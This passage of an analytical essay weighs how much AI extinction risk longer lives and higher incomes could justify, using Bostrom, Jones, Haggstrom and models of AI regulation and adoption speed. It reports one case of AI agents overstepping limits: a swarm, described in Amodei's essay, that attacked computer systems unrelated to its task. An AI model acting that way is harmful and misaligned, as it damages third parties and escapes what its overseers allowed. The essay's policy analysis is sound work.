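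Neither result shows that AI is lengthening lives. The rentosertib trial measured lung capacity, not survival, and psoriasis is rarely fatal. More important drugs may follow, but Primack and Rychlewski's *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026) reports that AI-derived drugs, like others, run into difficulty in Phase 2, where they must be shown to work in large and varied groups of patients. It cites *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited."

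The success of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, may be hard to repeat, according to an article in the Timmerman Report, a biotechnology newsletter. Protein structure was unusually well suited to AI, whereas researchers have much less informative data on most of the questions that decide whether a drug helps a patient.

This evidence is about today's tools, while Amodei's forecast is about AI that runs the research as well as suggesting molecules. The slow progress so far therefore does not refute him, but it shows that faster discovery alone has not been enough and that AI will also have to improve the later stages.

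Slowing aging could add far more years than better diagnosis or cures for single diseases, but it has the weakest evidence in people. Scott and colleagues considered metformin, a common diabetes drug, using results from 41,204 diabetic men with an average age of 75. If the results held for everyone, taking metformin from age 75 would raise life expectancy at 40 by about three years, more than curing cancer would. Scott and colleagues caution that large trials still have to confirm the effect and that it may be much smaller in people without diabetes.

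### How much risk the added years would justify

This illustrative table starts from Bostrom's 40 remaining years of life, assumes a constant risk of dying, and counts only added length of life, not changes in health or income. The last column assumes the new medicine arrives ten years after people take the risk, so some die before they can benefit.

| Extra years | What it might take | Acceptable risk, no discounting | Discounted at 3% a year | At 3%, gain arrives after ten years |
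|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Curing cancer | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | Cutting death rates by almost two-thirds at every age | 20% | 9% | 5% |
| 40 | Cutting them by 98%, or much slower aging | 50% | 23% | 15% |
| 1,360 | No aging at all | 97% | 44% | 31% |

The AI researchers' median estimates of extinction risk are 5 and 10 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate, a cure for cancer would not justify either risk, while ten extra years of life would justify the 5 percent risk if they came immediately. Anyone who thinks longer lives justify a risk well above 10 percent is therefore relying on AI to slow aging or cure nearly every disease.

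### What narrower AI could deliver

In the table, all the extra years come from the advanced AI that carries the risk. If safer, narrower AI could provide some of them, people should compare the advanced AI with a future that already includes those years. Suppose advanced AI would add ten years and narrower AI could provide eight of them. Without discounting, the acceptable risk for the advanced AI falls from 20 percent to 4 percent, because people would be risking 48 years of remaining life to gain two.

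Better diagnosis probably does not need the most dangerous systems. MAI-DxO works with different language models, so hospitals could use it even if developers stopped making those models more powerful. AlphaFold is also a narrow tool. Some obstacles to new drugs also have little to do with how intelligent AI is. The venture capitalist Robert Nelsen told Primack and Rychlewski that the industry needs more biological data and faster regulation. Another investor, Bijan Salehizadeh, said the largest costs come from running late-stage trials, and he doubts that AI will help much with the hard parts, such as enrolling patients at hundreds of sites.

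Opponents of slowing AI argue that a slowdown would delay life-saving medicines. The argument is serious if a slowdown would hold back something like Amodei's virtual biologists, but it is much weaker for drugs that AI has already designed, because those are waiting for trials.

Amodei would object that narrow tools cannot speed up biology tenfold, because his forecast depends on AI that plans and directs research on its own. That independence is also part of what makes advanced AI dangerous. In his September essay, Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and warns that a more capable swarm could cause catastrophic damage. He still expects AI to cure most major diseases, but he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

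Narrower AI lowers the acceptable risk by less if only superintelligence can stop aging. If safer tools added ten years of life and superintelligence could raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97 to 96 percent without discounting, and from 44 to 39 percent at a 3 percent discount rate. But nobody knows whether stopping aging requires superintelligence, or whether superintelligence could do it. A 50 percent chance that it could would lower the 44 percent figure to about 28 percent, even if narrower AI added no years.

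## Whose welfare counts

Bostrom's figure of 97 percent is based only on the welfare of people already alive, while Jones's 29 percent also includes people not yet born. With the same forecasts of what AI will do, the acceptable risk can be above 90 percent or almost zero, depending on whose welfare counts.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, on which the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill about 8 billion people. The people who would otherwise have been born later lose nothing, because they never exist. On an impersonal view, the loss also includes the lives they would have had.

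In everyday life, many people reason in a person-affecting way. They think parents must care for a sick child, but not that a couple must have another child just because that child would be happy. One reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper wrote that committed altruists hold such views sincerely, because creating happy people is not obviously altruistic while existing people suffer.

Bostrom does not claim that the view is correct. He told forum readers that it might be one part of a more complicated view, or deserve some votes in a "moral parliament," an imagined assembly in which each moral theory has influence according to its plausibility. He had also planned to analyze the impersonal view, but left it out to keep the paper from getting longer, and he admits that analysis might never get done.

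Haggstrom calls this caveat a "deniability clause." He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this half of the analysis first, since a misaligned superintelligence could arrive before the other half is published. The complaint has some merit, because Bostrom once worked out the other half and got a very different result.

### Bostrom's earlier case for patience

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how long it would be worth delaying new technology to make the future safer. He counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity spreads through space, its future could last for billions of years, and a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of that time. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he concluded that lowering existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects) by one percentage point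 would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

In the 2026 paper, delay does a lot of harm because the people whose welfare counts die while waiting. In Bostrom's basic timing model, 2.5 percent of them die each year, and each loses the chance of 1,400 more years of life. If launching now carried a 10 percent risk of extinction, waiting a year would be worthwhile only if it cut that risk by about 2.2 percentage points. Under the 2003 argument, with a future of a billion years, a cut of one ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough.

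The two papers count different people, so they do not contradict each other. Both have implications that are hard to accept. At today's rate of about 62 million deaths a year, some 620 trillion people would die during a 10-million-year delay that gained one percentage point of safety. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In a 2016 book, Haggstrom said he was extremely uneasy about politicians taking this literally as a guide to policy, and he now says the same of the 2026 paper, more forcefully.

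The impersonal view favors delaying superintelligence, but not giving it up forever. Suppose humanity would last a million years without it and a billion years with it. If people had to choose between launching now and never launching, launching would be the better gamble at any extinction risk below 99.9 percent. The 2003 case for caution depends on being able to launch later, when it is safer.

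### When future people raise the acceptable risk

Longtermists, who think effects on the distant future matter most, usually want society to take fewer risks with extinction. Jones's results with a lower discount rate support this position if AI only makes people richer, but not if it also halves mortality.

Applying Jones's formula to living people alone shows how much of this reversal comes from future generations. The table uses γ = 2 and infinite consumption, and assumes a birth rate of 1 percent a year, which would keep the population steady without AI. Jones subtracts the birth rate from the discount rate. Counting only living people removes that subtraction, so his rates of 1 and −0.45 percent become 2 and 0.55 percent.

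| Discount rate | Effect of AI on mortality | Counting people born later | Counting only people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| 0.55% | None | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| 2% | Halved | 30% | 24% |
| 0.55% | Halved | 91% | 36% |

If AI does not lengthen lives, future people have little to gain from the gamble, because ordinary growth would make them rich anyway, and they could lose their existence. If it does, counting future people raises the acceptable risk, because there would be so many more of them. If births stay at 1 percent of the population while deaths fall to 0.5 percent, the population grows by 0.5 percent a year forever and is 12 times as large after 500 years. This growth almost cancels a discount rate of 0.55 percent, so distant centuries count nearly as much as the present one. The total value of the future rises from about 180 times this year's welfare to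 2,000 times, before counting any gain in income. A 9 percent chance of the larger future is then worth about as much as the smaller one for certain.

Jones shows that endless population growth is not essential to the argument. In his simpler example, N people are born each year, each lives for LE years, and every year of life has welfare u(c). Without discounting, expected welfare in a typical year is

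W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

If 100 million people are born each year and live to 100, the population is 10 billion. If they live to 200, it is 20 billion. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double lifespans in this way, because a 50 percent chance of 20 billion people is worth as much as 10 billion for certain.

This assumes that a world with twice as many equally happy people is twice as good. Someone who judges a society by the average welfare of the people living in it would disagree, since each year of life is no better than before. Someone with a person-affecting view would not count the later generations, but would still value longer lives for people alive now.

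Even someone who accepts the assumption might reject the result. If people lived twice as long but had half as many children, the population would stay at 10 billion. Total welfare in a typical year would not change, so longer lives would not justify any risk to future generations. Jones's 50 percent figure therefore depends on a forecast about family size as well as a moral theory.

### The living do not face the same gamble

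How much risk people alive today should accept also depends on their age and income. Old people should accept far more than children for Bostrom's 1,400 years of life. With log utility, doubling consumption would justify a 25 percent risk for someone living on a fiftieth of the American average, 10 percent for the average American and 8 percent for someone with ten times the average.

Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is smaller for the years that people now living have left, because poor countries have younger populations. Bostrom argues that this does not cancel the effect of poverty, since people in poor countries still have fewer years left.

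People do not always want what would benefit them personally. An old woman might prefer a later launch for her grandson's sake, and he might prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

### Priority to the worse off

Some philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. This is different from the idea that an extra dollar helps people less the richer they are. Suppose a rich man has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so that $100 would help him as much as it would help a poor man. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would still prefer that the poor man got it.

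Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off favors launching superintelligence sooner, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or dying cannot wait for the risk to fall. But the size and even the direction of the effect depend on who counts as worse off. In a society of two people, one with 8 years left and one with 70, who both discount the future at 3 percent, the acceptable risk for 1,400 years of life is 44 percent if they count equally. Counting the older person double, because they have so little time left, raises it to 55 percent. Counting the younger one double, because they have had so little life, lowers it to 33 percent.

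Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived fewer years gives someone a stronger claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old deserves it more, since both face equally short lives. He thinks a person's total lifespan is a better measure. In rich countries, people around 80 probably do worst by that measure, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer. Giving 80-year-olds priority would again favor faster AI development.

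All of these measures rank people by how they would fare without AI. One could instead give priority to the people whose lives actually turn out worst. If a launch killed everyone, these would include children, who would have had some of the shortest lives. This priority favors caution, so concern for the worse off does not clearly support a faster launch.

### If only a few people get richer

Bostrom leaves aside who would receive the income from AI, though he notes that the leading country and the people who build the technology might gain the most. An example shows how much the distribution matters. Everyone starts with the same consumption and has log utility, and AI immediately doubles total consumption. In each row, the people who gain share all the extra consumption equally.

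| Share of people who gain | Acceptable risk for the whole population | Acceptable risk for someone who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Half | 8.4% | 15.5% |
| One in 10 | 3.8% | 29% |
| One in 100 | 0.8% | 43% |

The economy doubles in every row, but the acceptable risk for the population falls by more than nine-tenths between the first row and the last. People who gain nothing should accept no risk, while the 1 percent who gain become 101 times as rich and should accept a risk of 43 percent. If that 1 percent make the decision, they will take far more risk than the others would want.

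The result is worse if AI also takes away people's jobs. If the economy doubled but 99 percent of people lost a fifth of their consumption and the other 1 percent received everything else, average welfare would fall from 6 to about 5.8. Even a perfectly safe AI would make society worse off in this case. Sharing the income more widely could therefore do more to justify a given risk than making the economy grow faster.

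### Caring about more than one's own life

Bostrom's calculations include how long people live and how good their lives are. Jan Kulveit objected on the forum that ordinary people also want other things, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed, but replied that AI might help people understand the world and that the wish for humanity to survive belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

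That wish could greatly reduce the acceptable risk even if only living people count. Suppose people care as much about humanity's survival as about the rest of their own lives, and expect humanity to survive without AI. At a 3 percent discount rate, the acceptable risk for 1,400 years of life falls from 44 to 28 percent. If they care ten times as much about humanity's survival, it falls to 7 percent. The reduction would be smaller for someone who expects a war or an engineered disease to destroy humanity unless superintelligence prevents it.

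How much people care about future generations is hard to establish. Another forum reader said that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people were happy until they died. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on current citizens than on later generations, and often leave those generations with large debts. The reader replied that someone can care less about future people without being indifferent to extinction. This is a good reply, because a small concern for each future person can add up to a large total when there may be so many of them.

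Some evidence supports Bostrom. A reader of the forum version quoted a study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people asked in the most straightforward way "do not find human extinction uniquely bad." But they might answer differently after thinking about what extinction would prevent.

Philosophers also disagree about how bad extinction would be. Torres, in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three positions. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the deaths and suffering it involves. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of the future that would be lost. On pro-extinction views, a world without people would be better, although someone who believes this could still object to AI killing everyone. When the usual formula for acceptable risk counts only living people, it fits an equivalence view best. A further-loss view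 requires another term, like the one for humanity's survival above, and nobody knows how large that term should be.

One reader in the forum discussion also thought that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. If ten generations in a row had each taken a 10 percent risk of extinction, humanity would have had about a one-in-three chance of surviving. The comparison is not entirely fair, because no earlier generation had a technology with a serious prospect of stopping aging. But each generation would have ignored the people who came later, including everyone alive now.

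### Consent and public opinion

Haggstrom wants majority consent to superintelligence but not unanimity, because requiring unanimity would let a single person impose a ban. He considers it paternalistic to argue that people misjudge their own interests and would choose the gamble if they understood it. He can accept some kinds of paternalism, but not when it means taking a 95 percent risk of killing everyone for a chance at radically longer lives.

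A vote could give a very different result from the calculations above, because votes count equally no matter how much each person stands to gain or lose. If only one person in 100 got richer, the other 99 would have reason to vote no, even if the risk was below the 0.8 percent that maximizing total welfare would allow. Voters can also accept too much risk, because children, who have the most years to lose, and future generations could not vote.

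Bostrom expects processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate to settle the matter, so he thinks the practical question is how different groups should try to influence those processes. His prediction may be right, but it does not answer Haggstrom's complaint that a few people would be risking everyone's lives without permission.

Surveys often ask people how likely an AI catastrophe is. The answers do not show how much risk people would accept in return for a benefit, such as a 1 percent risk for a cure for cancer or a 10 percent risk for a much longer life. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a talk about the danger, an audience at Harvard University put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average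 of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent. The Harvard audience chose to attend the talk, so its members were probably more worried than the general public.

Researchers could ask about such trade-offs directly, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people whether they would give up chatbots for a given sum. Each person would see one risk and one benefit, and would accept or refuse the combination. Haggstrom guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk. The survey answers would test that guess better than estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, although the answers would be hypothetical and people find small probabilities hard to judge.

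## How uncertainty about the gains changes the acceptable risk

The calculations so far treat the size of the gain as known. But nobody knows whether AI will only make people richer or also lengthen their lives, and the acceptable risk is several times higher if it does both. A decision-maker therefore needs a single figure that covers both possibilities.

### Average the welfare first

With γ = 2, Jones's results imply that 10 percent growth alone would multiply total discounted welfare by about 1.05, and that the same growth with mortality halved would multiply it by about 1.41. Suppose these two outcomes are equally likely. With these rounded figures, the acceptable risk is 4.8 percent for the smaller gain and 29.1 percent for the larger one, which average to 16.9 percent.

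The average of the two cutoffs is too low. The decision-maker must decide before knowing which gain AI will bring, so the cutoff should be calculated from the average welfare. Survivors can expect 1.23 times the welfare they would have without AI, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7 percent. If the actual risk were 18 percent, someone who had averaged the two cutoffs would refuse AI, although accepting it would raise expected welfare by about 1 percent.

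The error from averaging cutoffs grows when the possible gains are further apart, because a cutoff can never exceed 100 percent, however large the gain. Without discounting, Bostrom's 1,400 years are worth 35 times the 40 years people have left. Suppose AI has a one-in-ten chance of delivering those 1,400 years and otherwise brings no gain. Averaging the cutoffs gives an acceptable risk of about 10 percent, while averaging welfare gives 77 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate, the figures are only 4 and 7 percent, so an unlikely gain raises the acceptable risk this much only for someone who gives distant years nearly full weight.

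Averaging consumption instead of welfare would also be a mistake. If AI is equally likely to double consumption or to multiply it by ten, consumption rises sixfold on average. With γ = 2 and no growth without AI, a guaranteed sixfold rise would justify a risk of 12 percent. The uncertain rise justifies only about 10 percent, because most of the extra consumption comes in the tenfold case, where people are already so rich that it adds little to their welfare.

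In a one-time decision, an uncertain risk counts the same as its average, provided the risk is independent of the size of the gain. For example, a risk that is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent lowers expected welfare exactly as much as a known risk of 10 percent.

### Large gains and large risks may come together

The risk is probably related to the size of the gain, since an AI that can only draft letters will bring neither a large gain nor an existential threat. Jones points out that the worlds in which AI greatly raises living standards are also the ones in which it seems most likely to threaten human existence.

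Suppose the high-gain case in the first example carries a 30 percent risk of extinction and the low-gain case carries none. The overall risk is then 15 percent, and expected welfare is half of 1.05 plus half of 0.7 × 1.41, or about 1.02. If the risk were 15 percent in both cases, expected welfare would be 0.85 × 1.23, or about 1.05. Concentrating the risk in the high-gain case therefore removes more than half of AI's net benefit, even though the overall chance of extinction is the same. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured how closely the gains and risks are correlated.

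If AI is dangerous only in the high-gain case, the acceptable overall risk falls from 18.7 to 16.3 percent. The drop is much larger for Bostrom's 1,400 years, from 77 percent to just under 10 percent. The higher figure applies if AI is equally dangerous whether or not it can stop aging, and the lower one applies if only an AI that can stop aging is dangerous.

Risk could also be higher when the gains are smaller, as in Jones's example of an AI that can hack but does little for growth. If the 30 percent risk came only with the smaller gain, expected welfare would be 1.07.

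When larger gains come with larger risks, it helps to know in advance which kind of AI one will get. A 30 percent risk is slightly too high for a gain of 1.41, so someone should refuse AI if they know it will bring the larger gain, and accept it if they know it will bring the smaller, safe one. Someone who cannot tell should accept, and will sometimes take a risk they would have refused with better information.

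### When the utility curve is uncertain too

Estimates of γ range from about 0.3 to 2.7, so the decision-maker is also unsure how much welfare any rise in consumption would bring. One response is to average over the possible values of γ. This is easy with Jones's curves because, at today's American consumption, they all have a yearly welfare of 6 and the same gain in welfare from one more dollar.

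In Jones's one-gamble model with 10 percent growth, someone certain that γ = 2 should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. A one-in-ten chance that utility is logarithmic raises this limit to 9.7 percent, almost the higher of the two median estimates from the survey of AI researchers. The small chance has a large effect because faster growth raises average yearly welfare much more with log utility (from 7 to 11) than with γ = 2 (from 6.5 to 6.83).

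The next table uses larger gains. It shows the acceptable risk when AI immediately and permanently raises consumption that would otherwise stay constant. In the last three columns, γ is 2 unless the column heading gives another value.

| Consumption (today = 1) | γ is certainly 2 | 1% chance that γ = 1 | 50% chance that γ = 1 | 1% chance that γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 13% | 21% | 13% |
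| 1,000 | 14% | 15% | 40% | 21% |
| 1 million | 14% | 16% | 55% | 78% |
| Without limit | 14% | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |

In the bottom row, the curve without a ceiling gives infinite consumption an infinite value. Since 1 percent of an infinite value is still infinite, the 99 percent chance that γ is 2 makes no difference. Jones rejects log utility partly because of this result, but switching to γ = 2 avoids it only for someone who is completely certain that utility has a ceiling.

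When the gains are finite, the possibility that log utility (γ = 1) is right raises the acceptable risk extremely slowly as consumption grows. If that possibility has a 1 percent chance, consumption would have to grow by a factor with more than 200 digits before the acceptable risk reached 50 percent. The possibility that γ is below 1 raises the acceptable risk at much smaller gains, and comparisons of what richer and poorer American workers pay for safety support such values.

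### Objections to averaging over curves

Averaging the curves requires a common unit of welfare, and no observation of how people behave could show which unit is right. One natural choice is to match the curves at today's consumption, where the evidence comes from. Another is to give every curve the same distance between death and the best outcome on offer, so that none counts for more just because its numbers are larger. The acceptable risk is then the simple average of the separate cutoffs. With this second unit, a 1 percent chance that utility is logarithmic raises the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 14.3 to 15.1 percent, whereas matching at today's consumption would make any risk below 100 percent acceptable.

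The evidence on γ also covers only ordinary differences in income. When we average across utility curves, the result depends mostly on the curve that rises fastest at incomes nobody has ever had, and every curve is a guess at those incomes.

These problems are a reason to prefer bounded utility. If every plausible utility curve has a ceiling, no outcome is infinitely good, and a tiny chance of a wonderful outcome cannot justify an almost certain catastrophe. A ceiling is also believable because people have only so many hours in a year to enjoy anything, although new products could keep raising the ceiling.

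A ceiling on welfare limits the acceptable risk much less if nobody knows how high it is. In Jones's formula, where yearly welfare today is 6, the ceiling is 6 + 1/(γ − 1). This gives 7 for γ = 2, 8 for γ = 1.5, 16 for γ = 1.1 and 106 for γ = 1.01. Someone who gives γ = 2 a 90 percent chance and γ = 1.01 a 10 percent chance faces an average ceiling of 16.9, of which the less likely value contributes 10.6. That person should accept a 64 percent risk of extinction for infinite consumption, even though welfare is bounded under both values.

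### When the worst losses dominate instead

Weitzman (2009) found a parallel problem with losses in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He asked how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in about two centuries, when climate change might have destroyed most of what would otherwise be available.

The expected value of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption depends on how widely future consumption might vary, which people must estimate from a limited number of observations. If they knew the spread exactly, they could use something like a bell curve, on which extreme disasters are so improbable that they hardly matter. Because they have to estimate it, they should use a curve with fatter tails, on which the probability of a disaster falls more slowly as the disaster gets worse. An extra unit of consumption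 also becomes rapidly more valuable as people get poorer. Weitzman proves that this rise in value always outweighs the fall in probability, so the guaranteed unit has infinite expected value. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes the expected value finite.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes that people die if consumption falls below some minimum, which he infers from the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth 100 years' consumption and the curvature is 2, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption. An analysis that ignored losses of up to 99 percent could therefore miss what matters most. He thinks the relevant value is that of civilization, presumably far higher than that of one life. As that value rises, the value of the guaranteed unit grows without limit. He calls this the dismal theorem, and warns that if one removes the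 infinity with an arbitrary bound, the answer depends on where one puts the bound. Answers that rely on the ceilings above likewise depend on where one puts the ceilings.

Nordhaus (2010) stresses that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Still, it can apply to curves with γ above 1. With γ = 2, yearly welfare (7 − 1/c) stays below 7 however high consumption rises, but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. At a hundredth of today's consumption, it is −93. Taken literally, the formula therefore implies that a 1 percent chance of surviving at that level would cancel the whole benefit of infinite wealth.

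Jones avoids this by considering only extinction, so the most anyone can lose is the value of their remaining life. A decision-maker who adds outcomes in which people survive in extreme poverty needs a minimum like Weitzman's, or those outcomes will dominate the expected value. Log utility has no upper or lower limit, so if the tails are fat enough on both sides, the expected gain and the expected loss are both infinite and expected utility is undefined.

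### More than one catastrophe

Other disasters also affect how much risk from AI is worth accepting. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) explains why economists cannot assess catastrophes one at a time. In its simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless prevented. People would permanently give up 40 percent of their consumption to prevent either one, but only 60 percent to prevent both, because each further sacrifice hurts more than the last.

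Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, since each is worth 40 percent of consumption by itself. But once people have prevented the first catastrophe, preventing the second is worth only a third of their remaining consumption and costs 35 percent of it, so they do best to prevent only one. In an example with three catastrophes, the best policy is to prevent two and leave alone the one whose prevention looks most worthwhile by itself.

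Governments therefore cannot work out separate budgets for AI safety, pandemics and nuclear war and add them together, at least if the budgets are as large as the 15.8 percent of GDP in Jones's baseline. For small programs, doing so causes little error.

Martin and Pindyck also find that if γ is above 1, preventing one catastrophe is worth more when other catastrophes threaten, because people who may end up poorer value extra consumption more. Their analysis extends to bonanzas, events that make everyone richer, which could include AI. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk for doubling consumption would rise from 7.7 to 16.7 percent if another disaster had already halved consumption.

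A risk of extinction from causes other than AI doesn't change the acceptable risk from AI if AI leaves it unaffected, because it lowers welfare by the same proportion with and without AI. If AI would remove that risk, the acceptable risk from AI rises. For example, an AI that multiplied welfare by 1.05 would justify a 4.8 percent risk of extinction, or 9.5 percent if it also eliminated a 5 percent risk from other causes.

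### Waiting for news

These calculations all assume that people decide once, based on what they know now. If they can learn more before deciding, uncertainty may be a reason to wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors can return to the old technology, but others are stuck with the new one and go on suffering the damage. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch when

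extra output now > chance that a disaster is coming × its yearly rate of arrival × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

The extra output from AI grows over time and the chance of a disaster falls, so sectors adopt AI one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption typically begins slowly and then speeds up.

In one example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

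The paper's main result is thus that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. This holds only if the damage would exceed the technology's output in the sectors that use it, and would grow in proportion to the technology's capabilities. Faster improvement then increases the net loss in sectors that cannot stop using the technology. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay forfeits a smaller share of them. If the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. When the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

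Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits human extinction only loosely. They assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to rich and poor people. Their calculation also works only if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate, so their 4 percent discount rate rules out the 10 percent growth that Jones considers.

A more serious limitation is that the model assumes people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. This is reasonable for misuses that researchers can recognize in advance, but much less so for a superintelligence that nobody has built, because 20 years without one would be no evidence that building it is safe.

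### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite. In his model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

In an example with invented numbers, there are two periods, and the second counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Using AI throughout the economy brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but if AI is harmful it also does damage of 4. If people could learn nothing, they should use AI only when the probability of harm is below 25 percent. The table shows how much of the economy should use AI in the first period.

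| Probability that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If people can stop using AI whenever they like, the chance to learn whether it is harmful is a reason to adopt it sooner. At a 35 percent probability of harm, using AI for the first period has an expected loss of 0.4, but it also shows people whether to continue, which is worth about 0.59. Trying AI is worthwhile as long as the probability of harm is below about 39 percent.

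If people can never stop using AI once they adopt it, how widely they should adopt it depends on how high they initially put the risk. At 20 percent, they would use AI everywhere if there were nothing more to learn, but they should keep it out of nearly a third of the economy in case the news is bad. At 27 percent, they would refuse AI if there were nothing more to learn, but a partial trial is worthwhile because they could expand it if the news is good. Above about 29 percent, even a trial is too dangerous.

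Gans contrasts this with learning in a laboratory, where people can learn about AI without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume something similar. Laboratory learning does not change how much people should use AI now if they can reverse their decision, but it tends to favor delay if they cannot.

People can observe and respond to the harms Gans has in mind, which include job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, but nobody can respond to extinction. Using weaker AI systems may still reveal dangers before they become fatal, but only if stronger systems fail in similar ways.

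### A speed limit on AI

Regulators do not know whether they will learn more from using AI or from waiting, and AI companies may know things that regulators do not. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a policy that works well even when regulators lack this knowledge. In their model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back down. Both scaling up and waiting can reveal whether the technology is dangerous. The company cares less about harms than society does, or gains more from success.

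Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, a maximum scale that the regulator sets for each date and revises as evidence comes in. The company may choose any scale up to the limit without paying a tax. The right limit is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly, given what it knows now.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better guaranteed result than the speed limit across all the ways the company might learn. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the speed limit does as well as direct control, which no policy can beat. If the company knows more, it might choose to stay below the limit. Because the company is more willing than society to take risks, anything that makes it slow down is also a good reason for society to want it slower.

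*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, found a similar guarantee for a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota. In the newer model, other policies can match the speed limit's guarantee at the start, but the speed limit is the only policy the regulator would always want to keep.

The theorem does not determine how high the limit should be, which still depends on the regulator's own estimates of the gains and dangers. It also applies only to a single company, with no rival abroad that could ignore the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a well-known 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal.

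Uncertainty is therefore a reason to move quickly where people can undo a mistake and need experience to discover it. A hospital may have to use a diagnostic tool to find out that it misleads doctors, but can then withdraw it. Caution makes more sense when building a much more capable system that nobody could switch off, as long as smaller steps or more time would reveal something about its dangers. Time might also let researchers reduce those dangers, although Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, emphasizes that nobody knows how productive safety research is. If waiting would neither teach people anything nor make AI safer, it would only postpone the same risk.

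## What a year of delay costs and what it buys

Governments and AI companies can slow down instead of launching a dangerous AI now or giving it up forever. Some people whom AI would have saved will die in the meantime, but researchers will have more time to make extinction less likely.

### The cost in lives

Each year 62 million people die, roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If AI would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would deprive 0.75 percent of humanity of the chance of a much longer life, while extinction would deprive everyone of it. If only people alive today count, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

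This threshold overstates the case for speed because it assumes AI would prevent every death, which no medicine does. If AI prevented half of them, reducing the risk of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points would be enough to justify a year's delay.

Such a cut is harder to achieve if AI is less dangerous to begin with. A year of safety work would have to remove only about 7 percent of a 10 percent extinction risk, but three-quarters of a 1 percent risk. People who think AI is already fairly safe therefore have much less reason to wait.

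A year's delay also postpones faster growth. In Jones's one-gamble model, starting 10 percent growth a year later lowers total welfare by about 0.7 percent with log utility and 0.2 percent with γ = 2, which puts a ceiling on utility. With such a ceiling, the lost income matters much less than the lost lives.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose a launch today has an 80 percent chance of going well, and a year of safety work would raise that to 82 percent. The chance of success would grow by 2.5 percent, because 2 is 2.5 percent of 80. Waiting is worthwhile if the background risk, meaning the chance of losing everything that year for some other reason, is below 2.5 percent. More generally, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows faster than background risk accumulates. Bostrom credits this rule to a 2021 model by Damon Binder.

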